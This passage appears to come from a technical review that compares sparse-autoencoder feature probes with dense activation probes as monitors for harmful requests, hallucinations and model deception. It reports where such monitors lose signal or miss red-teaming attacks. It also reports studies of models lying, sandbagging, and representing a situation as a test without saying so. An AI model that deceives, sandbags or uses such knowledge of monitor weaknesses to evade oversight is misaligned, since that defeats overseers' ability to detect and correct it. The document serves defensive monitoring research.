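Probes on max-pooled features generally outperformed a dense probe on the last token, except on film reviews, where they did worse when there were few training examples. About 1,000 features worked best at every training set size, but the number of features made little difference. For harassment, 10 features were competitive when the probe was trained on all the data. Selection loss can therefore be small even for a safety task, and a reviewer could read the full list of 10 features.

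Tillman and Mossing also trained the harassment and violence monitors on one kind of passage and tested them on another. One shift was from English to other languages, and the other was between single prompts and conversations of several turns. In two of the four combinations of monitor and shift, the feature-based probes did worse on the new kind of passage than dense probes that were equally good on the original kind. They did especially badly when the language changed, although Anthropic's features had done very well on that kind of shift. The two studies used different models, dictionaries and training texts, and nobody has tested which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

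### Is it the features or the pooling?

Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling was crucial for features but gave little or no benefit for the raw activation. To see why, suppose an activation has two entries and harm shows up as a high sum of the two on the same token.

| | First token | Second token | Highest value of each entry | Highest sum on any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 |
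| Harmful text | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) | 8 |

Pooling each entry separately combines values from different tokens and makes the two texts look identical. A feature that points along the harmful direction computes the sum on each token before pooling, so its highest value still separates them. Pooling works well only if each number means something by itself. The same is true of decision trees, which test one number at a time. In Bricken and colleagues' experiments, trees that used features did better than trees that used entries of the activation.

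But a dense probe can also score each token before pooling. McKenzie and colleagues describe probes that take the highest token score, take the highest average score over a sliding window of tokens, give high-scoring tokens more weight, or learn which tokens to attend to. A probe of the last kind, an attention probe, cut the win rate of Kantamneni and colleagues' pooled features by more than half. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI compared features with any of these probes. Their results show that pooled features can beat a dense probe that pools badly or reads a single token.

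Pooled features have one advantage over a simple attention probe because each feature can take its highest value from a different token. If "poison" appears in the first sentence and "recipe" in the last, the features for both words reach the classifier at full strength. An attention probe with one set of token weights has to split its weight between the two words. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using several sets of weights, each with its own scoring direction, and by first passing the activations through a small neural network.

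Another of Tillman and Mossing's tests suggests that the SAE helped by supplying hundreds of thousands of useful directions to pool along, not by setting most feature values to zero. They pooled the values that the encoder computes before that step, which are just weighted sums of the activation's entries plus a constant. A probe on these raw values did about as well as one on the finished features.

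Tillman and Mossing also put a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a dense probe on the last token of the whole prompt. This requires the model to process extra text, but it did best when labelled examples were scarce and about as well as pooled features when examples were plentiful. Combining the question with features brought little improvement. They suggest that both methods gather evidence spread over many tokens. The question leads the model to collect this evidence at the last token, while pooling collects it directly.

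That would also explain the film review results. If the model has already summed up the sentiment by the last token, the other tokens mostly add noise. Reading features at the last token alone did work better on the reviews than pooling them across tokens.

### What pooling adds to a rare feature

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, calculated how much a pooled feature can reveal. They wanted to detect when a language model answering from supplied documents contradicts them or adds unsupported claims. Such an error may affect only a few words, such as an invented date, so a feature that responds to it may be active on just one token.

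Suppose that an answer has *T* tokens and that a share π of all answers contain an error. A feature is active on each token with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> in answers with an error and *p*<sub>0</sub> in the others. Let Δ*p* be the difference between these probabilities and *p̄* their average. If the feature is so rare that *T p̄* is far below 1, the mutual information between its highest value *z̄* and the label *ℓ* is approximately

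$$I(\bar z;\ell) \approx \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{T(\Delta p)^2}{\bar p}$$

The chance that the feature is active anywhere in the answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>, or about *Tp* when *p* is small. The gap in this chance between the two kinds of answer therefore grows in proportion to *T*, and its square in proportion to *T*². The variance grows only in proportion to *T*, so the information, which is the squared gap divided by the variance, also grows in proportion to *T*.

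For example, suppose half of the answers contain an error and each answer has 100 tokens. The feature is active on one token in 1,000 in answers with an error and one in 5,000 in the others. It then appears at least once in 9.5% of the answers with an error and 2.0% of the others. The formula gives 0.019 bits, close to the exact value of 0.020 bits for whether the feature appears at all. A classifier that reads the feature on a single token gets only about 0.0002 bits. Pooling makes the feature about 100 times as informative, but 0.02 bits is still very little, so a detector would need to combine many such features.

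Pooling recovers this information, which a last-token probe ignores, but only for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on 5% of tokens in answers with an error and 3% in answers without one. In answers of 200 tokens, it will appear at least once in over 99% of both kinds, so its presence is almost useless for telling them apart. Its average would be more useful, because the feature is active on about 10 tokens in an answer with an error and 6 in an answer without one.

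The formula also assumes that tokens are independent and that an active feature is equally strong in both kinds of answer. It is most accurate when the two probabilities are close. If a feature never appears in correct answers, and half of the answers contain an error, the true figure is about 0.5*Tp*<sub>1</sub> bits, but the formula gives 0.36*Tp*<sub>1</sub>. It therefore understates the value of the features that would be most useful to a monitor.

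Xiong and colleagues' detector, RAGLens, ranks the pooled features by mutual information with the label and reads the top 1,000. For each feature, it learns a curve showing how the feature's value changes the estimated risk of an error, then adds up the results. With Llama-2-7B, RAGLens reached an AUROC of 0.84 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people have checked against their sources, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier method in the comparison.

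A thousand features is less than 1% of the dictionary, but the full activation has only about four times as many numbers. As the researchers reduced the count from 1,024 to 1, performance declined gradually, faster on some datasets than on others, so no single small number was enough for all of them. They also tested what pooling, selection and the learned curves each contribute. The table gives AUROCs for three kinds of answer in RAGTruth.

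| Features read | Classifier | Summaries | Answers to questions | Descriptions written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, last token | Learned curves | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.830 |
| All, max-pooled | Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| Selected, max-pooled | Logistic regression | 0.766 | 0.847 | 0.801 |
| Selected, max-pooled | Learned curves | 0.819 | 0.884 | 0.845 |

The two rows with logistic regression differ only in how many features the classifier reads, so comparing them measures selection loss directly. Dropping more than 99% of the features raised AUROC by 0.036 for summaries and 0.013 for answers to questions, but lowered it by 0.038 for descriptions written from data. The dropped features mostly added noise in the first two tasks, but some of them were useful in the third.

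Xiong and colleagues compared features with the activation by running the same steps on the activation's individual entries. The two did equally well with about 1,000 numbers, and the features performed better as the count shrank. This confirms that a single feature gives a classifier more information than a single entry does. It doesn't show that features beat a dense probe, because the comparison pools each entry separately, which is the step that fails in the two-token example.

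The researchers also measured how much accuracy is lost when the encoder sets small values to zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, the values from before this step gave higher accuracy than the finished features on all three datasets, by 2 points on RAGTruth, 4 on a set of news summaries and 12 on a set of meeting summaries. Tillman and Mossing had found no such loss in their tests, so the loss seems to depend on the task or the SAE.

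### A tie near chance

Two studies from 2026 deal with deception, which is harder to detect because the model may lie in ways that the training examples don't cover. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared dense activations with SAE features from the same layer of Gemma-2-27B in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. Their SAE probes read all 131,072 features in the dictionary, so the comparison involves no loss from feature selection. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie.

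The researchers conclude that features perform similarly to the full activation. In the table below, the first pair of columns gives the AUROC of logistic regression trained on the original dataset. The second pair comes from probes trained on one half of each test set and scored on the other half. Before these probes read the activation, they asked the model whether its last response was deceptive and filled in "No" as its answer.

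| What the model lies about | Activation, trained on other lies | Features, trained on other lies | Activation, trained on the same lies | Features, trained on the same lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
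| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

On the last three tests, the probes trained on other lies did no better than guessing. Moustafa and colleagues tried six kinds of these probes, and none scored above 0.58 on any of the three, whether it read the activation or the features. Two monitors that both fail will have similar scores however much information one has lost, so the similar scores here can't show that the SAE kept the signal.

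Scores as low as 0.31 are worse than guessing because the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues think the direction that indicates an ordinary fabrication may point the opposite way when a model falsely denies having dangerous knowledge. The features show this reversal slightly more strongly than the activation does. Reversing the score could in principle give a useful detector, but a designer would need labelled examples of the new lies to know that the score should be reversed.

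The right half of the table is a fairer test because the probes do detect lies there. Probes that read features score within 0.03 of those that read the activation, and tie with them on two of the four tests. The researchers did no significance tests, so these small differences may be noise. The SAE seems to have kept nearly all the usable information about these lies, at least for a probe that reads the whole dictionary and is trained on the kind of lies it will face. Smith and colleagues similarly found that encoding barely reduced performance on familiar harmful requests.

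### Choosing directions that carry over

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that reading only part of the activation can help a probe detect kinds of lies it wasn't trained on. Yoo and Skapars described each activation of Llama-3.1-8B using its first 100 principal components, rather than SAE features, and asked which of these components a probe should read.

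They trained every probe on 231 labelled answers from role-play scenarios in which the model has a chance to lie. Two of the three tests involve a simulated trader that has used insider information. In one, the trader decides whether to admit this in a report, and in the other, it is asked to confirm that it used no insider information. In the third test, called sandbagging, the model deliberately does badly on some tasks.

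To find the best components, Yoo and Skapars started with none and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the test domain. They still computed the probe's weights from the role-play data. They scored each finished probe on a part of the test set not used in the search.

| Test | Components chosen, on average | AUROC with the full activation |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 15 | 0.706 |
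| Insider trading, confirmation | 8 | 0.874 |
| Sandbagging | 14 | 0.606 |

The chosen components raised AUROC by 0.22 on the trading report and by 0.23 on sandbagging. Both scores came close to that of a probe trained directly on the test domain. So the activation contained a signal that carries over from role-play to the other lies, but a probe given the full activation relied on something else.

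Because the full probe had to fit about 4,000 weights from 231 examples, Yoo and Skapars tested whether any small set of components would help. They took the same number of components, choosing those with the highest variance. These matched the original selection only on the easy confirmation test and fell far behind on the other two. For the trading report, a search over the whole test set first chose components 6, 89, 62, 66 and 26, four of which were well down the list when ranked by variance.

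Keeping only the components that a role-play probe weighted most heavily also did no better than using the full activation. Ranking SAE features by how well they separate the training examples relies on the same kind of evidence. Even the components that best separated honest from deceptive answers in the test domain weren't reliable. With weights from role-play, they scored below 0.5 on sandbagging. A component is useful only if deception shifts it in the same direction in both settings, and deception can shift it in opposite directions even when it separates the classes well in each.

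These gains required labelled examples of the lies that were meant to be new to the monitor. Someone who has such examples could train on them directly. Yoo and Skapars did this and got AUROCs of 0.936 on the trading report and 0.869 on sandbagging. The search shows that a small set of directions would have worked, but it gives no way to find them before the new lies appear.

To choose which components to keep, the researchers had a language model read the role-play answers at the two extremes of each component, describe the contrast, and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and the researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 twice.

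| Test | Full activation | 19 components chosen by description | Components chosen with test labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The chosen components did better than both the 19 with the most variance and the 81 left over. One chosen component contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, which could plausibly apply to many kinds of lie. But the ratings were far from perfect, since the language model gave only a 3 to two of the five components that the label-guided search had found for more than one test.

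This is close to the experiment Sam Marks had wanted, in which someone uses their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe reads. It worked well on one hard test but only slightly on the other, where an AUROC of 0.662 is still too low for a useful alarm. The experiment used only one model and one training set.

### Distraction or signal?

A detector that has never seen a harmful example should gain the most from reading fewer features, because it can't learn to give irrelevant ones no weight, as a classifier with plenty of labelled examples can. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built detectors without using harmful examples. The simplest one sorts harmless texts into clusters by their SAE features, then scores a new text by how far its features are from the average of the nearest cluster, counting only the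 features most often active on harmless texts.

Ignoring the other features raised AUROC substantially in two of the six models tested, from 0.781 to 0.900 in GPT-oss-20B and from 0.766 to 0.856 in Gemma 4 26B, where the detector read just 25 features. In the other four models, AUROC changed by no more than 0.014 in either direction. Each feature the detector counts adds random variation to the distance, and without harmful examples there is no way to tell which variation to ignore.

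The features themselves gave less of an advantage than one comparison suggests. Averaged over the five larger models, a detector that measures distance from a cluster scored 0.692 with a learned version of the activation and 0.806 with SAE features. With the restricted list of features, it scored 0.904, but two standard statistical methods that read the full activation scored 0.893 and 0.903. Chen and colleagues' best detector averaged 0.909. It scores a text by how badly a selected set of features reconstructs the activation, so it also uses the part of the activation that those features miss.

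A dense probe trained on labelled harmful examples outperformed all of these detectors, scoring between 0.972 and 0.993. At a 5% false-positive rate, the simple feature-based detector caught between 26% and 68% of harmful cases in the larger models, while the dense probe caught at least 90%. The simple detector also tends to flag unfamiliar harmless text as harmful. When Chen and colleagues added harmless texts from two unfamiliar sources, its AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the harmful and unfamiliar harmless examples brought it back to at least 0.96, but the test sources were then no longer new to the detector.

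The list of features is also a risk because it includes only features that are common in harmless text. A feature that is active only when someone asks about nerve gas would be left out, so the detector would have to detect such a request from unusual values of ordinary features.

When labelled data comes from many sources, reading only features can discard useful signal while keeping distracting information. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents, using 18 datasets and holding out one whole dataset at a time for testing. On the held-out datasets, a dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.912, and a probe on SAE features had 0.838. The dense probe had scored 0.996 when its training and test texts came from the same datasets. The two probes read different layers, but this probably doesn't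 explain the gap, because moving the dense probe to the SAE's layer slightly improved its accuracy.

Fomin then looked for shortcuts, features that are useful only because of which datasets are in the training set. If *w_j* is the weight of feature *j* in the full classifier and *w_j*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> is its weight after retraining without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

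A value near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out, while a value near or below zero means its weight disappears or changes sign when some dataset is removed. By this measure, between 28% and 44% of the top features were shortcuts, depending on the model. A classifier could also identify which dataset a text came from more accurately using the SAE features (96.6%) than using the activation (89%), even though the probe on the features was worse at recognizing new attacks.

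How much a monitor loses therefore depends on which features it reads, as well as how many. An SAE keeps what helps it reconstruct ordinary text, and a designer usually keeps the features that best separate the training examples. Both methods can favour features that reflect a dataset's formatting over a rare sign of danger. Reading fewer features removes irrelevant information when the classifier has too few examples to learn what to ignore, or when the designer has evidence from outside the training set about which directions will carry over to new cases, but it removes useful information when new cases depend on directions that looked unimportant in training.

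## How can a designer measure the loss and reduce it?

The published losses depend heavily on the task, the dictionary and the test texts, so a designer cannot use them to determine how much a particular monitor loses. Designers can measure the loss themselves by training several probes on their own data, which takes little compute once they have stored the activations.

### Five probes on the same texts

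The designer needs labelled training texts, a validation set for tuning, and at least two test sets. One test set should resemble the training texts, and another should differ from them in ways that are likely in deployment, such as new jailbreaks, other languages or much longer prompts. The designer then trains a linear probe on each of five inputs: the full activation, the reconstruction, all the features, the *k* features that the monitor will read, and the error vector.

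All five probes must pool tokens in the same way, because pooling alone can decide whether a monitor works. Kramár and colleagues compared probes that read the same full activations of Gemini. The probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, but 99% of such requests within very long prompts. A design that used the highest scores missed only 0.4% of the requests in long prompts. The safest rule is to score each token and then pool the scores, which works for all five inputs. If the monitor will pool each feature separately, an extra probe can measure the effect.

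The probes also need equally careful tuning, though not identical settings, since a probe with 500,000 weights may need a much stronger penalty on its weights than a probe with 16. Poor tuning can be mistaken for lost information. On datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' collection, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while the logistic regression from Kantamneni and colleagues' earlier study had 0.944. Kramár and colleagues blame training settings chosen for much larger probes. The gap is nearly three times the encoding loss that Smith and colleagues measured on unfamiliar harmful requests. Probes that contain a small neural network also vary with the random seed, so every input should get the same number of training runs.

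For each probe, the designer records the AUROC and the recall at the alarm threshold. The designer sets a separate threshold for each probe on validation texts, because the probes' scores are on different scales. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimized a weighted error, in which one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions counted less than missed attacks. The designer should then check the false-alarm rate again on unfamiliar harmless texts. The design that took the highest scores raised false alarms on 0.3% of short harmless prompts but on 7.8% of very long ones.

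### Reading the gaps

Suppose the five probes have these AUROCs:

| Input | Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| All features | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 16 features | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Error vector | 0.97 | 0.85 |

On unfamiliar texts, the encoding loss is 0.03 and the selection loss is 0.12. A perfect SAE might therefore recover only a fifth of the total loss if the monitor still read 16 features chosen in the same way. This designer should read more features or choose them differently before training a new SAE. If most of the loss were encoding loss, reading more features would help little.

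If the probe on all features does much worse than the probe on the reconstruction, it probably has too few training examples for its many weights, since in principle it can match the other probe's output exactly. If the probe on all features does better, the encoder's thresholds have probably turned a pattern that a linear probe can't use into one that it can. The test can't reveal a loss if all five scores are close to 0.5, because it is too hard, or close to 1, because it is too easy.

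The features may contain the same information that gives the error vector its score of 0.85, so that score doesn't prove that the features lack anything. To find out, the designer can give the error probe's score to the feature-based probe as an extra input, as Bricken and colleagues did. These scores should come from texts that the error probe wasn't trained on, or they will look more reliable than they are. If recall on unfamiliar texts then rises, the features were missing something, at least in a form that a linear probe can use.

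### How many test texts are enough?

A rate *p* measured on *n* independent texts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 harmless texts, a measured false-positive rate of 1% means ten false alarms, and the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. Recall is also uncertain, because the designer uses these texts to set the threshold. In the earlier two-signal example, the monitor that reads both signals would catch 60% of harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 0.5% and 77% at 1.8%.

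Harmful texts are usually scarcer than harmless ones. A recall of 70% measured on 100 harmful texts has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the true figure could easily be 61% or 79%. Even large developers have this problem. Kramár and colleagues' test set has 33,132 short harmless prompts but only 431 attacks from automated red teaming, in which a language model rewrites harmful requests to get past the monitor. If a probe misses 23% of those attacks, that miss rate has a standard error of 2 points.

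Fortunately, the designer mainly needs the difference between two monitors, and testing both on the same texts measures it more precisely. Suppose a dense probe catches 70 of 100 harmful texts and a feature-based monitor catches 60:

| | Features catch it | Features miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe catches it | 58 | 12 |
| Dense probe misses it | 2 | 28 |

If each monitor were tested on its own 100 texts, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 6.7 points and could easily be luck. On shared texts, both monitors catch 58 and both miss 28, so the difference depends only on the other 14, of which one monitor catches 12 and the other catches 2. The standard error is then 3.6 points, and if the monitors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. With 1,000 texts in the same proportions, the standard error would be 1.1 points. Using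 the same texts helps because some texts are hard for any monitor, and an unlucky number of hard texts then lowers both recalls instead of just one.

These figures are calculated with fixed thresholds. To account for uncertainty in the thresholds, the designer can repeatedly draw new samples from both the harmless and harmful texts, reset the thresholds each time and measure how much the difference varies.

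The formula also assumes that the texts are independent, but variants of the same request are not. Kramár and colleagues made 17,108 test prompts by applying a list of jailbreaks to the harmful requests in a set of 918. If a monitor fails to recognize one request, it may miss every variant of that request. The designer should therefore resample each request together with its variants, or the results will look more precise than they are.

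### Reading more features, from more layers

Reading more features is the simplest way to reduce selection loss, and it closed much of the gap to the dense probe in Delisle and Tan's experiments. Reviewers then have a longer list to check, though usually only a few of the features are active on a given text.

The monitor can also read features from several layers. Ordinary SAEs waste some of their capacity in this case, because the residual stream carries much of its content unchanged from layer to layer and each dictionary has to represent it again. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove this repetition. They pick a few layers and fit a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts the activation at each chosen layer from the one before:

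$$r = x_{\text{later}} - (A\,x_{\text{earlier}} + c)$$

They then train the later layer's SAE on the remainder *r*. The table shows the accuracy of probes on features from seven layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Features read | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.817 | 0.859 |
| 5 | 0.865 | 0.901 |

Reading five features from an ordinary SAE instead of one raised accuracy by 0.079, more than ReSAE training did at any number of features. ReSAE also helped less when more of the SAE's features were active at once. On Pythia-1.4B, it raised accuracy with five features from 0.849 to 0.879 at an L0 of 40, but made almost no difference at an L0 of 320. ReSAE reconstructions explained less variance than ordinary ones, another case of worse reconstruction accompanying better classification.

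Poduval and colleagues don't compare their probes with a dense probe, so we can't tell how much of the loss remains. Their method also changes what a feature means. If the model recognizes a harmful request at layer 6 and carries that signal forward, the SAE at layer 10 may not show the signal, because the linear map already predicts it. A monitor built on these SAEs therefore has to read all the chosen layers.

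### A slower search for the right features

Encoding loss has proved harder to reduce. In Smith and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on chat data removed only a fifth of it on unfamiliar requests, and removing the dominant direction hardly changed classification in Delisle and Tan's tests. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tries a bigger change. It replaces the SAE with an older method that searches separately for the best features for each activation:

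$$\min_z\; \tfrac12\,\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

Here *D* is the dictionary, and λ sets the penalty for large or numerous feature values. Training alternates between searching for the values *z* and improving *D*.

The argument for this method is that it can recognize new combinations of concepts. Suppose an activation has two entries but represents three concepts, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Every text contains two of them at equal strength, and a text is harmful if it contains A. In the training data, harmful texts contain A and B, and harmless ones contain B and C. A new attack combines A and C. The three possible pairs form the corners of an equilateral triangle, so the attack is as far from the harmful training texts as from the harmless ones. If a linear probe's boundary is halfway between those two groups, the attack falls on it. A search using the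 three directions finds that A and C are the only pair that adds up to this activation, provided that no concept can have a negative strength.

A linear probe therefore needs many more dimensions than a search does to read concepts reliably. The paper estimates that if 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, a search can recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method needs about 20,000. Many models have around 4,000 dimensions, which falls between the two estimates, though both ignore constant factors.

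In experiments on artificial data with up to 500 concepts, the method classified about 92% of unseen combinations correctly, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it learned the wrong directions and did worse than the linear probe. Real models probably represent far more concepts than that.

On real activations, the gains were small. The probes read all the features, so these accuracies involve no selection loss:

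| Model | Raw activation | SAE features | Features from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

Both rows are averages over eight text-classification datasets. In Gemma, the search scored about 1.2 points higher than the SAE and improved on it in every dataset. It also beat the raw activation, but by only 0.17 points in each model. With 1,000 test texts per dataset, each average for Pythia has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so it would take a paired comparison to show whether that lead is real.

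These tests also don't test the main argument, because their texts resemble the training texts. No public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural language. A designer could build a small one by leaving, say, all role-play requests about poisons out of the training data while keeping role-play requests on other topics and poison requests without role-play.

The search also takes about 400 times as much arithmetic as an SAE's encoder, because it runs 200 steps per activation and each step multiplies by the dictionary twice, while the encoder needs only one such multiplication. That is more arithmetic than Gemma-2-2B needs to process the token. A monitor could practically run the search only on texts that a probe requiring less compute has already flagged.

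### Keeping the full activation in the monitor

A designer can avoid encoding loss entirely by giving the probe the error vector along with the reconstruction. The two add up to the activation, so a probe that gives them the same weights is a dense probe. People can still partly understand its alarms because its score on a token can be split, as in a circuit study, into a contribution from each feature, a constant and a contribution from the error vector.

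Suppose the alarm threshold is 5 and a request scores 6, with 2.5 from a feature for pathogens, 1.5 from one for aerosols, 0.4 from all other features and the constant, and 1.6 from the error vector, which is the part that no feature explains. The reviewer can see that the pathogen and aerosol features supply most of the score, but that without the error vector the request would have scored 4.4, below the threshold. If the error vector supplied most of the score, the reviewer would know not to trust the feature names as an explanation.

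In this arrangement, the dense probe triggers the alarms, and people use the features only to check them. The SAE then causes no missed detections, although some alarms are still hard to explain because its features are incomplete.

A designer could also raise an alarm when either the dense probe or the feature-based monitor does. If each has a false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%. In the paired example above, the feature-based monitor caught only two texts that the dense probe missed, so combining them would add at most 2 points of recall. The designer might gain more by lowering the dense probe's threshold until it raises as many false alarms as the combined monitor.

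### What developers use

Google's monitors for Gemini read the full activation at a middle layer. Kramár and colleagues compared many pooling methods, several prompted language models and some probe designs that an automated search found. They didn't include a classifier that reads SAE features, so their study doesn't measure how much a feature-based monitor would lose.

According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic's probes read all layers and evaluate the request together with the answer, while Google's evaluate only the request. Both companies pass uncertain cases to a language model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists activation probes as the lowest tier of the company's internal monitoring, below a model that reviews behaviour and an agent that investigates it.

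If a probe sends texts to a second stage for review, a designer should measure recall at the threshold for sending them, because the second stage never sees the texts that the probe dismisses. The probe can send far more texts to the second stage than it could raise alarms about, which changes the size of the loss. In the two-signal example, a probe that sends 8% of harmless requests to the second stage sends 92% of harmful ones if it reads both signals and 72% if it reads only one. The gap is 20 points, compared with 32 at a 1% false-positive rate.

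Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic also runs some newer readable monitors in production, based on tools that translate activations into text. Its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason to read activations is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a text-based monitor to catch.

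*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for a small reconstruction error. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model's internals represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

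The descriptions became more informative during training, but we can't tell from that how much they still leave out. Like an SAE, the tool is trained to reduce reconstruction error, not to keep what a monitor needs. A 100-token description, with a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, can hold at most about 1,560 bits, not much more than the 1,050 bits of the SAE code in the earlier example. A designer can use the five-probe test here with small changes. A probe on the rebuilt activation measures what the description lost, and a language model that judges the description replaces the probe on *k* features. The baseline is still a dense probe on the original activation, scored on the same texts.
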